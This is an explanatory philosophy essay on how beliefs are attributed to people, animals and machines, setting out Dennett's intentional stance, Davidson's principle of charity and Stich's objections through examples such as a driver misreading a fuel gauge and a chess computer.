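# Function, malfunction and rationality as grounds for attributing beliefs to minds and AI systems

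## What it means to attribute a belief, and how beliefs and mechanisms can fail

To attribute a belief is to say that a person, an animal or a machine takes the world to be a certain way. For example, someone might say that a neighbour thinks the shop closes at six, that a frog takes a moving speck for a fly, or that a language model (an AI system trained on text) believes Paris is in France. People routinely attribute beliefs to explain and predict what others do. Philosophers of mind disagree about what makes such an attribution correct. Their answers appeal to rationality, similarity to ourselves, or the functions of mechanisms, and they differ most clearly when a belief or mechanism fails.

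### Belief, desire and content

Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. In this sense, a belief need not involve doubt or deep conviction. Most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), and nobody has more than a few of them in mind at once. They share a role in action. In Mandelbaum and Ballarini's example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and believes there is some in it. Her action depends on both the desire and the belief. If she didn't want a beer, she would stay in her chair, and if she thought the fridge was empty, she might go to the shop instead. A belief that doesn't match the world is mistaken, whereas a desire that doesn't match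 it is only unsatisfied.

The content of a belief is the way it represents the world as being. Someone who believes that the earth moves has a belief with the content that the earth moves. On the account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, that belief is true if and only if the earth does move. Other attitudes can have the same content, as when one person hopes that it will rain, another fears that it will, and a third believes that it will. A belief's content determines what the world would have to be like for the belief to be true, so two beliefs about the same weather can differ in truth. On a bright, freezing morning, the belief that today is sunny is true and the belief that today is hot is false.

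Anyone who wants to explain belief in terms of states inside the head has to explain both how a state gets its content and why it counts as a belief with that content rather than a desire. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) distinguishes these two tasks. The dispute over function and rationality is mainly about how states get their content.

A theory of content must allow for error, and the simplest theory does not. It holds that a state represents that a cat is present if and only if a cat's presence causes every occurrence of the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) tests this crude causal theory on Joan, who sees a small fox and forms the belief that she usually forms on seeing cats. Joan has made a mistake, but the theory implies that she hasn't. Because a fox has now caused the state, its content becomes something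 like "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true. The same reasoning would turn every other error into a true belief. A workable theory therefore needs a standard, independent of whatever triggers the state on a given day, by which the fox is a wrong cause. Much of the disagreement among theories of content is over where that standard comes from.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

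In *Intentional Systems*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) approached belief through prediction. He described three strategies, which he called stances, that someone playing against a chess computer might use to predict its next move.

A player who takes the *physical stance* predicts the machine's reply by applying the laws of nature to its actual state and tracing the effects of each input. This works in principle, but there are far too many variables in practice, so people keep the physical stance for cases where one plain fact settles the matter, such as when the machine is unplugged or flooded. The *design stance* ignores the physics. A player who knows the program predicts the reply by following its instructions and assuming that every functional part works, whether those parts are strategy-generators, multipliers and dividers, or transistors. Someone who expects a typewriter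 bell to ring near the margin relies on design in the same way.

The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for that, even for their designers. That left the *intentional stance*, which means treating the machine as a rational player, supposing that it wants to win and has certain information (or misinformation) about the board, and working out its best move. Dennett thought it was a small step from there to calling the information the computer's beliefs and the goals its desires. He declined to say whether the computer really has beliefs, since the prediction is the same whatever the information and goals are called. The same person can also change stance with the job, whether playing against the machine, redesigning it or repairing it. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further, claiming that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts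 reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense.

Dennett wrote in the 1971 paper that malfunction can be predicted only from the physical stance. Someone predicting from the design stance assumes that nothing will break. Someone predicting from the intentional stance assumes this too, and also that the design is good, so the prediction can fail even when every part works. For example, a chess program may run exactly as written and still lose its queen because it looks too few moves ahead. Dennett allowed one exception, for products built to fail after a set time, because breaking down is in a sense part of their working properly.

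People make loose predictions of failure without using physics. A chess player, for example, may predict that her opponent will forget about the knight once the queen moves. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stephen Stich (2011) quotes a later note in which Dennett attributes such predictions to rough experience of human frailty. Dennett thought that rigorous support would turn them into predictions from the design stance or the physical stance.

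### A driver and a fuel gauge

People use the word "mistake" for several kinds of failure. A driver and her fuel gauge can illustrate the differences. Her tank holds forty litres and is a quarter full, and the needle points to a quarter.

Suppose the driver glances down in a hurry, takes the needle to be at three-quarters and drives past the last petrol station in town. She has a *false belief*, because her state represents the tank as three-quarters full and it isn't. Philosophers call this misrepresentation, a mismatch between a content and the world, whatever its cause. Dennett pointed out in 1981 that false beliefs occur among true ones. Here, the driver is right that she is in her car, that the dial measures petrol, and that the needle looks high to her. Dennett had already held in 1971 that the concept of belief would have no application unless beliefs were true more often than not.

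A driver who reads the fuel dial correctly can still reason badly. She knows that she has ten litres and that the car burns eight litres every hundred kilometres. That is enough for 125 kilometres, but she miscalculates and concludes that she can go 200. This is a *faulty inference*. Stich describes inference as the tolerably coherent process by which beliefs generate further beliefs, and hers went wrong between the premises and the conclusion. His own examples are an astronaut who works out the setting for his controls by hand, gets it wrong and sends his craft into a spin, and a boy at a lemonade stand who gives the wrong change because he isn't yet good at sums. Bad reasoning and false belief often occur together, but either can occur alone. If the next petrol station is 100 kilometres away, the driver who miscalculated still has a true belief that she will reach it. The hurried driver,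 who thinks she has thirty litres, may calculate correctly from that figure that she can go 375 kilometres, and be badly wrong.

A *broken mechanism* is a different kind of problem. The pineal gland's function is to secrete melatonin. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a gland with internal damage keeps that function even though it can no longer secrete any. It malfunctions, meaning that it fails to do what it is for. Similarly, an injury to the driver's visual system could make a needle at a quarter always look to her like a needle at three-quarters, however carefully she looks. Her belief about the tank is as false as the hurried driver's, but the hurried driver could correct the mistake by looking again. The broken part could also be in the car. If the float in the tank has jammed high, the driver ends up wrong even though her eyes and reasoning are working properly.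 If it has jammed at a quarter, she is right by luck for as long as the tank happens to be a quarter full.

Low sun can produce the same false belief even when nothing is broken. It casts the needle's shadow on the three-quarters mark, and she mistakes the shadow for the needle, as anyone with good eyes might. Here a *sound mechanism* is operating in *unusual conditions*. Dennett's example is an alarm clock full of liquid helium. The clock may have no defect, but we can no longer predict from its design when it will ring, and have to use physics instead.

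### Finding out what someone believes, and what makes it so

To a passenger, the hurried driver, the injured driver and the driver in low sun look much alike. Each says there is plenty of petrol left and drives past the petrol station, so the passenger concludes that she thinks the tank is fairly full. He could be good at attributing beliefs in this way while having no idea what makes the attributions true.

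In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) separated the question of what determines a person's beliefs from the question of how anyone could discover them. He imagined someone who knew every physical fact about a fictional man, Karl, including the charges of his particles, his whole physical history and the causal connections among those facts. This all-knowing observer was a way to dramatize Lewis's question, "how do the facts determine these facts?", where "these facts" are Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis allowed that the physical facts might determine them only up to a point. If the physical facts fit two interpretations equally well, nothing further makes one of them right. Philosophers call this indeterminacy.

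Rival accounts of belief don't all try to explain the same thing. Philosophers who derive content from functions usually mean to say what content is, much as chemistry explains what water is, and people could recognise water without chemistry. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill can think that Mavis knows it is Tuesday without thinking about the functions of anything in her head. Stich, by contrast, set out to describe what ordinary people do when they attribute beliefs to one another. Evidence about how people attribute beliefs therefore bears heavily on Stich's account, and much less on an account of content in terms of function. Dennett connects the question of what belief is with the question of how people attribute it. On his 1981 account, belief is a perfectly objective matter, but only someone who takes up the intentional stance can discern it, and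 only the success of the resulting predictions can confirm it.

### Where three views part over the driver

Dennett divided the theories that treat belief as partly a matter of interpretation into "normative" and "projective" ones. Fodor and Lepore quote the passage in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*. Views based on function are a third kind.

On the *normative view*, a system's beliefs are mostly those it ought to have, given its senses, needs and history. On Stich's *similarity view*, which belongs to Dennett's projective family, to say that someone believes that p is to say that she is in a state like the one that would make the speaker sincerely assert p. On the *functional view*, a state's content depends on the function of the mechanisms that produce or use it. That function is usually understood as what past selection favoured the mechanisms for doing.

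All three theorists can accept that the driver in low sun has a false belief, but their explanations differ. The normative theorist says she believes what anyone ought to believe given what reached her eyes. The similarity theorist says the speaker would have said the same in her place. The functional theorist can say that her visual system is sound and that the odd lighting doesn't change what its states are for.

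The views disagree more sharply about the driver's arithmetic mistake. If she believes that she has ten litres and that the car burns eight every hundred kilometres, she ought to believe that she has 125 kilometres left, but she believes she has 200. A strict normative theorist must either find another belief that would make 200 a sensible answer (perhaps she thinks the tank is bigger than it is) or concede that she falls short of the ideal and lower the standard for her. On the similarity view, her mistake is no puzzle, because the people who attribute beliefs make similar mistakes themselves. On the functional view, her beliefs about the tank and the car can keep their contents however badly she calculates, and whether anything in her has malfunctioned is a separate question.

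The functional view treats the injured driver's case as a malfunction. Her visual system still has the function of registering where the needle stands, so the state it produces can represent the needle as being at three-quarters even though the system is failing to perform that function. On Dennett's 1971 view, the physical stance explains the breakdown itself, and the intentional stance applies once she acts sensibly on what she seems to see. A similarity theorist doesn't need to know whether anything is broken, only how far her state leads to the inferences and words that it would lead to in the speaker. If the injury impairs only her reading of dials, the speaker can readily say that she believes the tank is three-quarters full. But if she also no longer connects a full tank with being able to drive, the speaker may have no sentence that fits what she believes.

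## The view that a system believes what it ought to believe

On the normative view, we find out what the driver believes by asking what she ought to believe, given her eyesight, her interests and where she has been. The case for this method is that it works, and that people have no other way to make most of their predictions about one another, even though it can seem to confuse how people think with how they should think.

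### Dennett's three rules

Dennett (1981), in *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, gave three rules for treating something as an intentional system, his term for anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts. Stich quotes them:

- A system has the beliefs that it ought to have in view of what it can perceive, what it needs to know and what has happened to it so far. Most of them are true and bear on its life.
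- It has the desires that it ought to have in view of what it needs biologically and how it can best get it. Evolved creatures therefore want to survive and reproduce, and want food, security, health and whatever else seems to them to serve those ends.
- Its behaviour consists of the acts that would be rational for an agent with those beliefs and desires.

The "ought" in these rules concerns good design, not morality. A chess computer ought to register that its queen is under attack only in the sense that a well-designed player with access to the board would register it. In his 1971 paper Dennett said that rationality, for the chess computer, meant only optimal design relative to a goal and a set of constraints. As Stich explains, Dennett expected a fuller normative theory of rationality to replace these rules, one closely related to decision theory, game theory and the logic of belief.

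### Working out what a caller will do

In an example from "True Believers", an observer hears only Mrs Gardner's side of a telephone call in her kitchen. The caller is coming home early, within the hour, and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully. The observer predicts that within an hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle in a paper bag. Dennett doesn't spell out the steps behind this prediction, but they can be worked out from his procedure.

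The observer first treats the caller as a rational agent and attributes beliefs. Dennett's working rule is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and available from its experience. The caller lives in the house and so knows where it is. The caller has just heard Mrs Gardner ask for wine, so knows that she wants some, and has probably driven past a shop that sells it. The caller has also driven past several hundred lampposts, but the observer attributes no belief about how many because the number doesn't matter to the caller. Similarly, most people in a room never learn the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, though they could easily work it out.

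The rule is that exposure to a fact is normally enough for knowing it. People hold one another to this quite strictly. If a man was awake and watching while someone loaded a gun, hardly anyone will accept his claim that he didn't know it was loaded.

The observer next attributes desires to the caller, starting with the basic ones Dennett lists, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The observer then adds desires for whatever the caller takes to be the best means to them. The caller wants to get home alive and wants the dinner to go well, and so wants the wine. People can also express desires that no observer could otherwise guess, such as a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette with half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy.

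The observer then predicts the act from the beliefs and desires together. Someone who wants wine, knows where to buy it and has promised to be home within the hour will stop at the shop, get back into the car and drive home. The observer can't predict which shop the person will choose or which hand will hold the bag. Dennett counts this lack of detail as a strength, because the prediction is true in whichever of many ways the person carries out the errand.

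### Why a false belief needs a history

A rule that attributes only truths credits people with too many beliefs, because they forget things, and it leaves out every false belief. Dennett answers that anyone who attributes a false belief has to give a special explanation of how it arose, and that this explanation will consist mainly of true beliefs.

In his first case, a person falsely believes something because Jones said it, but correctly believes that Jones said it, that Jones is fairly clever and that Jones did not intend to deceive anyone. In his second, a person falsely believes that there is a snake on a barstool, but correctly believes that he seems to see a snake there, that he is sitting in a bar and that the stool is less than a yard away. A false belief has to start somewhere, perhaps in an illusion, a failing memory or somebody's fraud, but it forms only alongside other beliefs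 that are true.

People hesitate to attribute an obviously false belief to someone without an explanation of how the person came to hold it. A man in a bar once telephoned a biologist colleague of Dennett's to settle a bet over whether rabbits are birds. When the biologist said no, the man swore and hung up. Perhaps he really had believed that rabbits are birds, but a listener would want to know how anyone could come to believe that while knowing what a rabbit is.

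It follows that most of anyone's beliefs are true. Dennett doubted that people could agree on a way to count beliefs, but thought that under any such count the rule about relevant truths would cover all but a small portion, say less than ten per cent. He considered Democritus, the ancient Greek atomist, as a possible counterexample, and supposed that his entire physics was false. Democritus must still have had an enormous number of humdrum beliefs about which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals. Dennett answered the objection that the false physics infected those beliefs too by arguing that Democritus could have forgotten his theory and kept almost all his beliefs about his sandals.

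When Dennett claims that the large majority of a person's beliefs are true, he is counting beliefs so ordinary that nobody would bother to state them. A person could therefore be wrong about nearly everything in physics, religion or politics and still have mostly true beliefs.

### When the predictor has to change stance

The special story explains a mistake by showing that it made sense from the person's point of view, but a breakdown has no such explanation. The three rules give a predictor no reason to expect that the driver who miscalculated her range would get 200 kilometres rather than 80 or 300. Which wrong answer she reaches depends on how her reasoning actually works. To predict it, someone needs to know about her habits of calculation, which means taking the design stance, or about damage to her brain, which means taking the physical stance.

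The change of stance can be gradual. Dennett imagined a creature that uses modus ponens, inferring "B" from "if A, then B" and "A", on some subjects but not on others. A predictor could drop the general rule and give the creature a separate rule for each subject on which it reasons correctly. Each further defect lengthens the list of special rules and makes the predictions less certain, until the predictor is describing how the creature is built and no longer assumes that it is rational.

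Some failures leave no good answer about what the person believes. A partly melted amplifier has no correct wiring diagram, and Dennett thought that people who seem to deceive themselves, or to believe contradictory things, can be in a similar condition. Suppose someone sincerely asserts two contradictory sentences. An interpreter must either preserve her rationality by saying that she can't mean one of them, or take her at her word and attribute an irrational set of beliefs to her. Dennett held that neither choice is stable. Her introspective reports can't settle the matter, because the interpreter has to interpret those too.

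### In what sense belief is objective

If belief attribution is a way of making predictions, beliefs might seem to exist only for those who need it to predict behaviour. Dennett took this objection from Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict human behaviour particle by particle. They could view people as engineers view thermostats, so it seems that, from the Martians' point of view, people wouldn't be believers at all.

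Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. He could have placed the order with countless other movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the market would have gone on in much the same way. Somebody orders 500 shares in all these possible events, but Martians who tracked only the particles wouldn't know that the events had this in common, however accurate their predictions were.

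The call to Mrs Gardner illustrates the same point. A Martian could also predict the arrival of the car and the bottle, but only by tracking a huge number of interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. The observer in the kitchen knows none of this, yet predicts correctly after hearing one side of the call. A Martian without the concepts of belief and desire could not explain how the observer did it.

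Dennett therefore held that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it would succeed is a matter of fact. On his view, a system believes that p if and only if the most predictive interpretation of it includes the belief that p. Predictors use what the system ought to believe to search for an interpretation, but predictive success is what makes the interpretation correct. If a predictor attributes a belief that the driver ought to have, and she keeps behaving as though she lacks it, the attribution is wrong.

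Successful predictions also justify attributing beliefs and desires only if the attributions add something. Dennett considered a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but everybody already knew it would, so the attributions add no predictive power. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, looks for the added value in how attributions unify different behaviours. An animal may seek food in many ways in response to different sensory inputs. These behaviours have in common that the animal wants food and thinks it can get some, whereas physiology is unlikely to find anything they share with one another but not with the rest of what the animal does.

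This view does not require a separate sentence in the brain for each belief. Dennett thought some version of that hypothesis would probably turn out to be true, but he treated it as a further empirical claim, and doubting it is no reason to doubt the pattern in behaviour. He also accepted that two interpretations might sometimes predict behaviour equally well, with no fact to decide between them, though he thought this possibility negligible in practice for human beings. He borrowed a codebreaking analogy from the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which a longer coded message is less likely to fit two unrelated decodings.

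### Davidson's principle of charity

The American philosopher Donald Davidson also held that a believer must be largely rational and largely right, but he reached this conclusion by asking how someone could come to understand a speaker while knowing nothing in advance about what she believes or what her words mean. Suppose the interpreter can at least tell which sentences the speaker holds true. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, the interpreter then faces a circle, because learning what the speaker's sentences mean requires knowing what she believes, and vice versa.

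If a stranger assents to an unfamiliar sentence whenever rain begins to fall, her assent alone does not show what the sentence means. It may mean that it is raining, if that is what she believes, or that the sun is shining, if she mistakenly believes that. Davidson's solution was to hold belief steady while working out meaning. The interpreter assumes that the stranger mostly believes what is true, as far as the interpreter can judge, and so takes the sentence to be about rain.

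This assumption is the *principle of charity*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into coherence, which means looking for logical consistency in the speaker's thought, and correspondence, which means taking her beliefs to largely agree with the facts. Davidson also called it "rational accommodation", and according to Lander University's philosophy site, he wanted interpreters to "optimize" agreement. That leaves room for error. If a garden sprinkler has just soaked the window the stranger is looking through, the best interpretation may be that she wrongly thinks it is raining.

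Amoretti and colleagues stress that Davidson considered charity constitutive of interpretation, meaning that without it nobody would be interpreting at all. Dennett instead recommends assuming rationality because the assumption yields predictions, which he expects it to do because evolution has designed creatures well. If the assumption fails for some object, the object isn't an intentional system and the predictor tries another stance. Davidson's argument doesn't depend on a premise about evolution, but it covers only creatures whose speech someone could interpret, whereas Dennett applied his rules to mice, clams and chess computers as well.

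Both views also imply that if several theories of a person's beliefs meet the norms of rationality equally well, nothing determines which is right. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that, for Davidson, attributions of belief must answer to norms of rationality and consistency across everything the person does and says. Rawling thinks many theories will meet those norms equally well, perhaps infinitely many.

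### Does prediction require rationality?

Dennett's main argument for assuming rationality begins with a mouse that can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another. Everyone expects it to go for the cheese. Dennett argued that to predict this, the predictor must suppose that the mouse believes there is a cat to the left, believes that if there is, it had better not go left, and puts the two beliefs together. Otherwise the mouse might hold both beliefs and still walk up to the cat. The same goes for any other set of beliefs. Unless the predictor assumes that the system believes what follows from them, attributing them has no predictive power, because the system might still do something "utterly stupid".

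Fodor and Lepore call the assumption behind this argument the *closure principle*. Under this principle, if p entails q, anyone who represents a creature as believing p must also represent it as believing q. Taken literally, this is far too strong, since someone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem. Dennett agreed that no actual system is ideally rational. In 1981 he said that a predictor should start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards, and that the system only needs to reach the conclusions that matter to what it is about to do.

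#### Inference that works 87 per cent of the time

Fodor and Lepore reply that prediction doesn't require perfect rationality. Suppose that creatures who believe p, and believe that if p then q, go on to believe q 87 per cent of the time. Attributing beliefs to them would still be useful for predicting what they do. And if people really are that reliable, the assumption that they are mostly rational is true, so someone who relies on it to make predictions isn't idealising or interpreting anyone.

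To measure how often people fail to believe what follows from their beliefs, researchers would need to establish that a person believes two premises and then check separately whether she believes the conclusion. Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, objects to this method. He imagines a 999-page true-false questionnaire on which people mark both premises true and the conclusion false 13 per cent of the time. Readers of the results would wonder whether those people had understood the sentences. If they kept giving the same answers after an explanation, that would be the best possible evidence that they hadn't. So a failure to draw the conclusion also counts against the claim that the person believed the premises. Dennett calls this the Quinian circle, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

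He thinks looking inside the head wouldn't avoid the problem. Even if neuroscientists found sentences stored in the brain, they would have to show that these were beliefs and not merely memorised sentences, and they would need to assume that the brain's owner was rational to translate its code.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who hopes to collect beliefs one at a time and measure rationality afterwards, but it doesn't restore closure. The driver who thinks she can go 200 kilometres shows in many other ways that she knows what ten litres is, so a charitable interpreter can attribute the premises to her and also conclude that she got the sum wrong. The argument rules out a person who hardly ever draws the conclusions she should from her beliefs, but not one who fails to do so 13 per cent of the time.

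Dennett had offered another defence in 1971. If poor chess players made an average of three illegal moves a game without noticing, we would say that they were breaking the rules of chess, not playing a different game that permits three illegal moves. He argued that the frequency of bad inferences likewise measures how far people fall short of the norm for belief and gives no reason to change it. The analogy helps only if rationality defines belief as the rules define chess, and Fodor and Lepore dispute that it does.

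#### The moon and the knight fork

Some predictions seem to succeed because people aren't rational. The moon looks bigger near the horizon than overhead, and anyone can predict that a stranger will see it that way. Fodor and Lepore point out that psychologists aren't sure whether unconscious inference produces the illusion, so the prediction can't depend on how rational that inference is. They also describe a chess player who always falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. His opponent can predict this without knowing what is wrong with his planning. Sailors on the Atlantic coast of the United States predict the summer winds in the same way, though few know what causes them.

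Fodor and Lepore conclude that prediction needs only intentional laws, which are reliable regularities in how one mental state leads to another or to behaviour. Such a law would support predictions whether or not the transition it describes was rational. They think that even rational behaviour can often be predicted this way. A customer expects tomorrow's newspaper because the newsboy intends to deliver it and people generally do what they intend to do. She may never have considered why delivering it is rational for him.

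Dennett answers that these regularities are facts about design. The chess player probably has a bias in how he discards possible lines of play, and the moon illusion is probably a tolerable side effect of something else that the visual system does well. He doubts that there are any intentional laws. Some candidate laws only reflect how people attribute beliefs. For example, nobody would say that a person believes five is greater than three unless she also believes three is less than five. A law without such a rational connection would look very odd. His example is a law that everyone who wants to go to Paris also prefers candy to flowers as a Valentine's Day present, for no reason at all.

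The moon illusion is a better candidate than either of those, since it is neither a truism about interpretation nor an absurd coincidence. But calling it a fact about design doesn't explain how people who know nothing about the visual system can predict it. Fodor and Lepore are right that these people have simply seen it happen. A defender can still reply that the chess player's habit counts as falling for forks only if he wants to keep his pieces, knows how knights move, and makes other moves that mostly make sense in that light. If he moved pieces at random, he would lose some to knights, but nobody could say he had overlooked the threat. Fodor and Lepore anticipate this appeal to background rationality and say that it needs an argument. The chess example provides part of one, because it shows that people identify this lapse by contrast with competent play, though it doesn't show that every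 mental state works like that.

#### Shmeliefs

In 1971 Dennett went beyond claiming that prediction needs rationality. He wrote that a system for producing false beliefs can't even be described coherently, because nothing so defective would deserve to be called a belief system. Fodor and Lepore are willing to suppose that he is right about the word "belief". In that case, they say, perhaps people have "shmeliefs" instead, which play the same role as beliefs and have the same truth conditions, but needn't be mostly true by definition. Natural selection might even have made people's shmeliefs mostly true. The only difference would then be that a creature could have mostly false shmeliefs but not mostly false beliefs.

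The example shows that a definition of "belief" can't settle how minds must be. To answer it, a defender of the view needs a reason to think that a creature's states couldn't have content at all unless they were mostly true and coherent. Davidson's circle is more likely to supply one than Dennett's argument from prediction. If the only way to give a state content is to find the interpretation that makes best sense of the whole creature, then an interpreter who finds mostly false shmeliefs has chosen the wrong interpretation. But that reply assumes that only interpretation fixes what a state is about. If causes or biological functions can fix it, a creature's states could keep their contents even if most of those states were false.

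## Stich's objections to attribution by what a system ought to believe

Fodor and Lepore deny that prediction requires rationality. Stich had already raised a more practical complaint in "Dennett on Intentional Systems", first published in 1981. He argued that if people replaced the ordinary notion of belief with one built on Dennett's rules, they could no longer describe one another's mistakes. Dennett defended his position in "Reply to Professor Stich" (1980) and again in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981).

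### The notion of belief that Dennett wanted

Dennett didn't claim that his three rules capture everything people mean by "belief". He thought that folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, was messy and in places close to incoherent, and he wanted to replace it with a cleaner notion. Stich explains that Dennett modeled this on a proposal by the logician Alonzo Church. Mathematicians had a rough idea of an "effective procedure", a method that someone can carry out by following rules mechanically. Church proposed identifying this with the exact notion of a function a Turing machine can compute. Nobody can prove that the two notions match, but mathematicians generally accept the exact one because it is clear and serves the same purpose. Dennett hoped to improve the notion of belief in a similar way, while keeping "the parts of folk psychology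 worth caring about".

One of those parts was moral responsibility. Dennett held that only creatures with beliefs and desires can act responsibly, so evidence that people have neither would threaten their standing as moral agents. Such evidence could turn up if believing that snow is white meant having a particular brain state or running a particular program, because people may not all share one. Dennett avoided the risk by making his notion of belief neutral about what goes on inside. He imagined two robots, Ruth and Sally, that behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's, while Sally's are different. Attributing Mary's beliefs to all three predicts their behavior equally well, so on Dennett's account all three have them.

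Dennett added that Sally's delays and errors might not match Mary's. He treated this as a minor qualification, but Stich's objections start with errors. Below, an "ideal belief" is a belief in Dennett's improved sense, taken strictly. A system has all and only the ideal beliefs it ought to have. These beliefs never contradict each other, and they include everything that follows from them.

### Mistakes that an ideally rational system couldn't make

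Stich's astronaut may have sent his craft into a spin by miscalculating the setting for his controls, or by forgetting to allow for the pull of a nearby asteroid that he knew about and could see through the window. People rely on ordinary explanations like these when they excuse someone, blame him or call him absent-minded. But neither explanation makes sense for an ideally rational system. If the astronaut's beliefs about his speed and surroundings entail the right setting, then an ideally rational astronaut would believe that it is the right setting, leaving the spin unexplained.

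Stich raises a similar objection about desires. Jones, a healthy and successful writer with many friends, says he wants to die and kills himself. Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he buys a chocolate bar and eats it. Brown collects spiders, though they are worth nothing and he doesn't find them pretty. He dislikes the heat but spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for another spider. Stich considers the first two desires irrational, and thinks it implausible that Brown *ought* to want his spider. If people had only the desires they ought to have, none of the three men would have these desires, but they plainly do.

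Brown's case is the least troubling of these for Dennett, who already allowed for desires that nobody could guess until someone expresses them, such as a desire for a mushroom omelette. Smith's case is harder to accommodate because he wants the chocolate even though he believes he has an excellent reason to leave it alone.

Dennett knew about examples like these. Stich finds two responses to them in Dennett's work, which he calls the *hard line* and the *soft line*, and complains that Dennett often seems to endorse both in a single paper.

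### The hard line

On the hard line, believers are ideally rational by definition. When a person falls short of this ideal, the predictor stops talking about beliefs and predicts the lapse from the design or physical stance. Stich quotes a passage in which Dennett describes how reluctant people are to do this. If a prediction fails, they first suppose that the person lacked some information, perhaps because he didn't hear or doesn't know English, or that he had different priorities. They question his rationality only after that, and in extreme cases they give up the intentional stance, as they sometimes do with the insane.

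Stich thinks that this is wrong about familiar mistakes. In his example, a neighbourhood boy sells him lemonade and gives him two cents too little in change. If Stich followed Dennett's order, he would first wonder whether the boy thinks quarters are worth only 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Instead, he first assumes that the boy isn't yet very good at doing sums in his head. Similarly, when a volunteer in a psychology experiment gets a difficult reasoning puzzle wrong, most people assume that she made a mistake in reasoning, not that she misunderstood the instructions or didn't want the right answer.

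A defender of the hard line can point out that "not very good at sums" describes the boy's abilities, so it already belongs to the design stance. But a customer who explains the mistake this way still treats the boy as a believer. She thinks he wants to give the right change, knows what a quarter is worth, and believes he has given it, so she expects him to hand over the missing two cents if she tells him about the error. Her explanation combines a fact about his arithmetic with ordinary beliefs and desires, which the hard line doesn't allow.

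Stich suspects that Dennett was thinking of mistakes so strange that we can't imagine making them ourselves. He contrasts two factory employees. Oscar, an engineer, has to review planned operations and halt any that might lead to an explosion. Three years after an explosion, he appears before a board of inquiry. An independent expert testifies that the data Oscar had logically entail a certain equation, which every competent safety engineer recognises as a sure sign of trouble. Oscar replies that nobody knew at the time that the data entailed it, because the proof needs a theorem that a Professor Brain at Cambridge established six months after the accident.

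Otto has a more junior job. He has to memorise a list of instructions, including one to order everyone out of the building if the red light flashes. The light flashes and Otto does nothing. He might have been asleep, failed to learn the list, or had some sinister motive. But it would be no excuse to say that he had memorised the instruction, was paying attention and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation.

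Oscar and Otto each fail to draw a conclusion that follows from what they believe, so by the standard of ideal rationality they have the same defect. But people readily accept Oscar's explanation and find Otto's baffling. Oscar's case also counts against a weaker standard, which Dennett adopted in 1981, that requires a system to reach only the conclusions that matter to what it is about to do. The equation mattered enormously to what Oscar was about to do, but it would still be absurd to say that he believed it.

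Dennett cited Quine to support the view that inconsistent beliefs are a problem for anyone attributing them. Stich replies that Quine was worried only about obvious inconsistency, which, unlike subtle inconsistency, suggests a bad translation. In *Minimal Rationality* (1981), Cherniak reads Quine more as Dennett does, and says that Quine often writes as if a correct translation must preserve perfect consistency. Whatever Quine intended, the factory examples favour treating only obvious inconsistency as a problem.

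Dennett also wrote that there is no coherent "intentional description" of a person who avows contradictory beliefs. Stich thinks this phrase is ambiguous. If it means a description of the person as an ideally rational system, Dennett's claim is true by definition and uninformative about people. If it means an ordinary description in terms of beliefs and desires, the claim is false, since we can coherently say that a man has miscalculated his bank balance. Psychologists who study reasoning errors describe them in the same ordinary terms. Their hypotheses would be incoherent before anyone tested them if only the beliefs of an ideally rational system counted as beliefs.

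### Whether natural selection makes creatures rational

The hard line would be easier to accept if departures from the ideal were rare, and Stich finds an argument that they are in Dennett's remarks about evolution. Dennett said that we could take the intentional stance towards exotic creatures on another planet if we had reason to suppose that natural selection had operated there. Stich reconstructs the reasoning as follows. Natural selection favours true beliefs, and therefore favours ways of forming beliefs that generally produce true ones in a creature's natural environment. So most of an evolved creature's beliefs will be true, and most of its ways of forming them will be rational. The reconstruction is partly guesswork, since Dennett conceded in his 1980 reply that he had left his claim "so open-ended that it is hard to argue against efficiently".

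Stich first objects that selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. He imagines an animal with many suitable foods available. One of them makes it ill once, and it immediately concludes that everything like that food is poisonous. Suppose, for example, that two of ten similar kinds of berry are poisonous. The animal now has eight false beliefs and two true ones. The false beliefs do it very little harm, because it has plenty of other things to eat, and either of the true ones may save its life. Selection could easily favour such an animal over one that tasted each berry to find out.

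The strength of this objection depends partly on what the animal believes. Stich stipulates that it falsely believes the berries are poisonous, but it would behave in the same way if it believed, correctly, that they might be. Dennett attributes true beliefs where possible, so he would favour the second description, and a critic who insists on the first needs another way to settle what the animal believes. Even on Stich's description, the animal must be right about many things, such as where the berries are and what they look like, or it couldn't avoid them. His example shows that selection can favour a process that usually produces false beliefs, which undermines the argument from evolution but leaves open whether most of a creature's beliefs are true.

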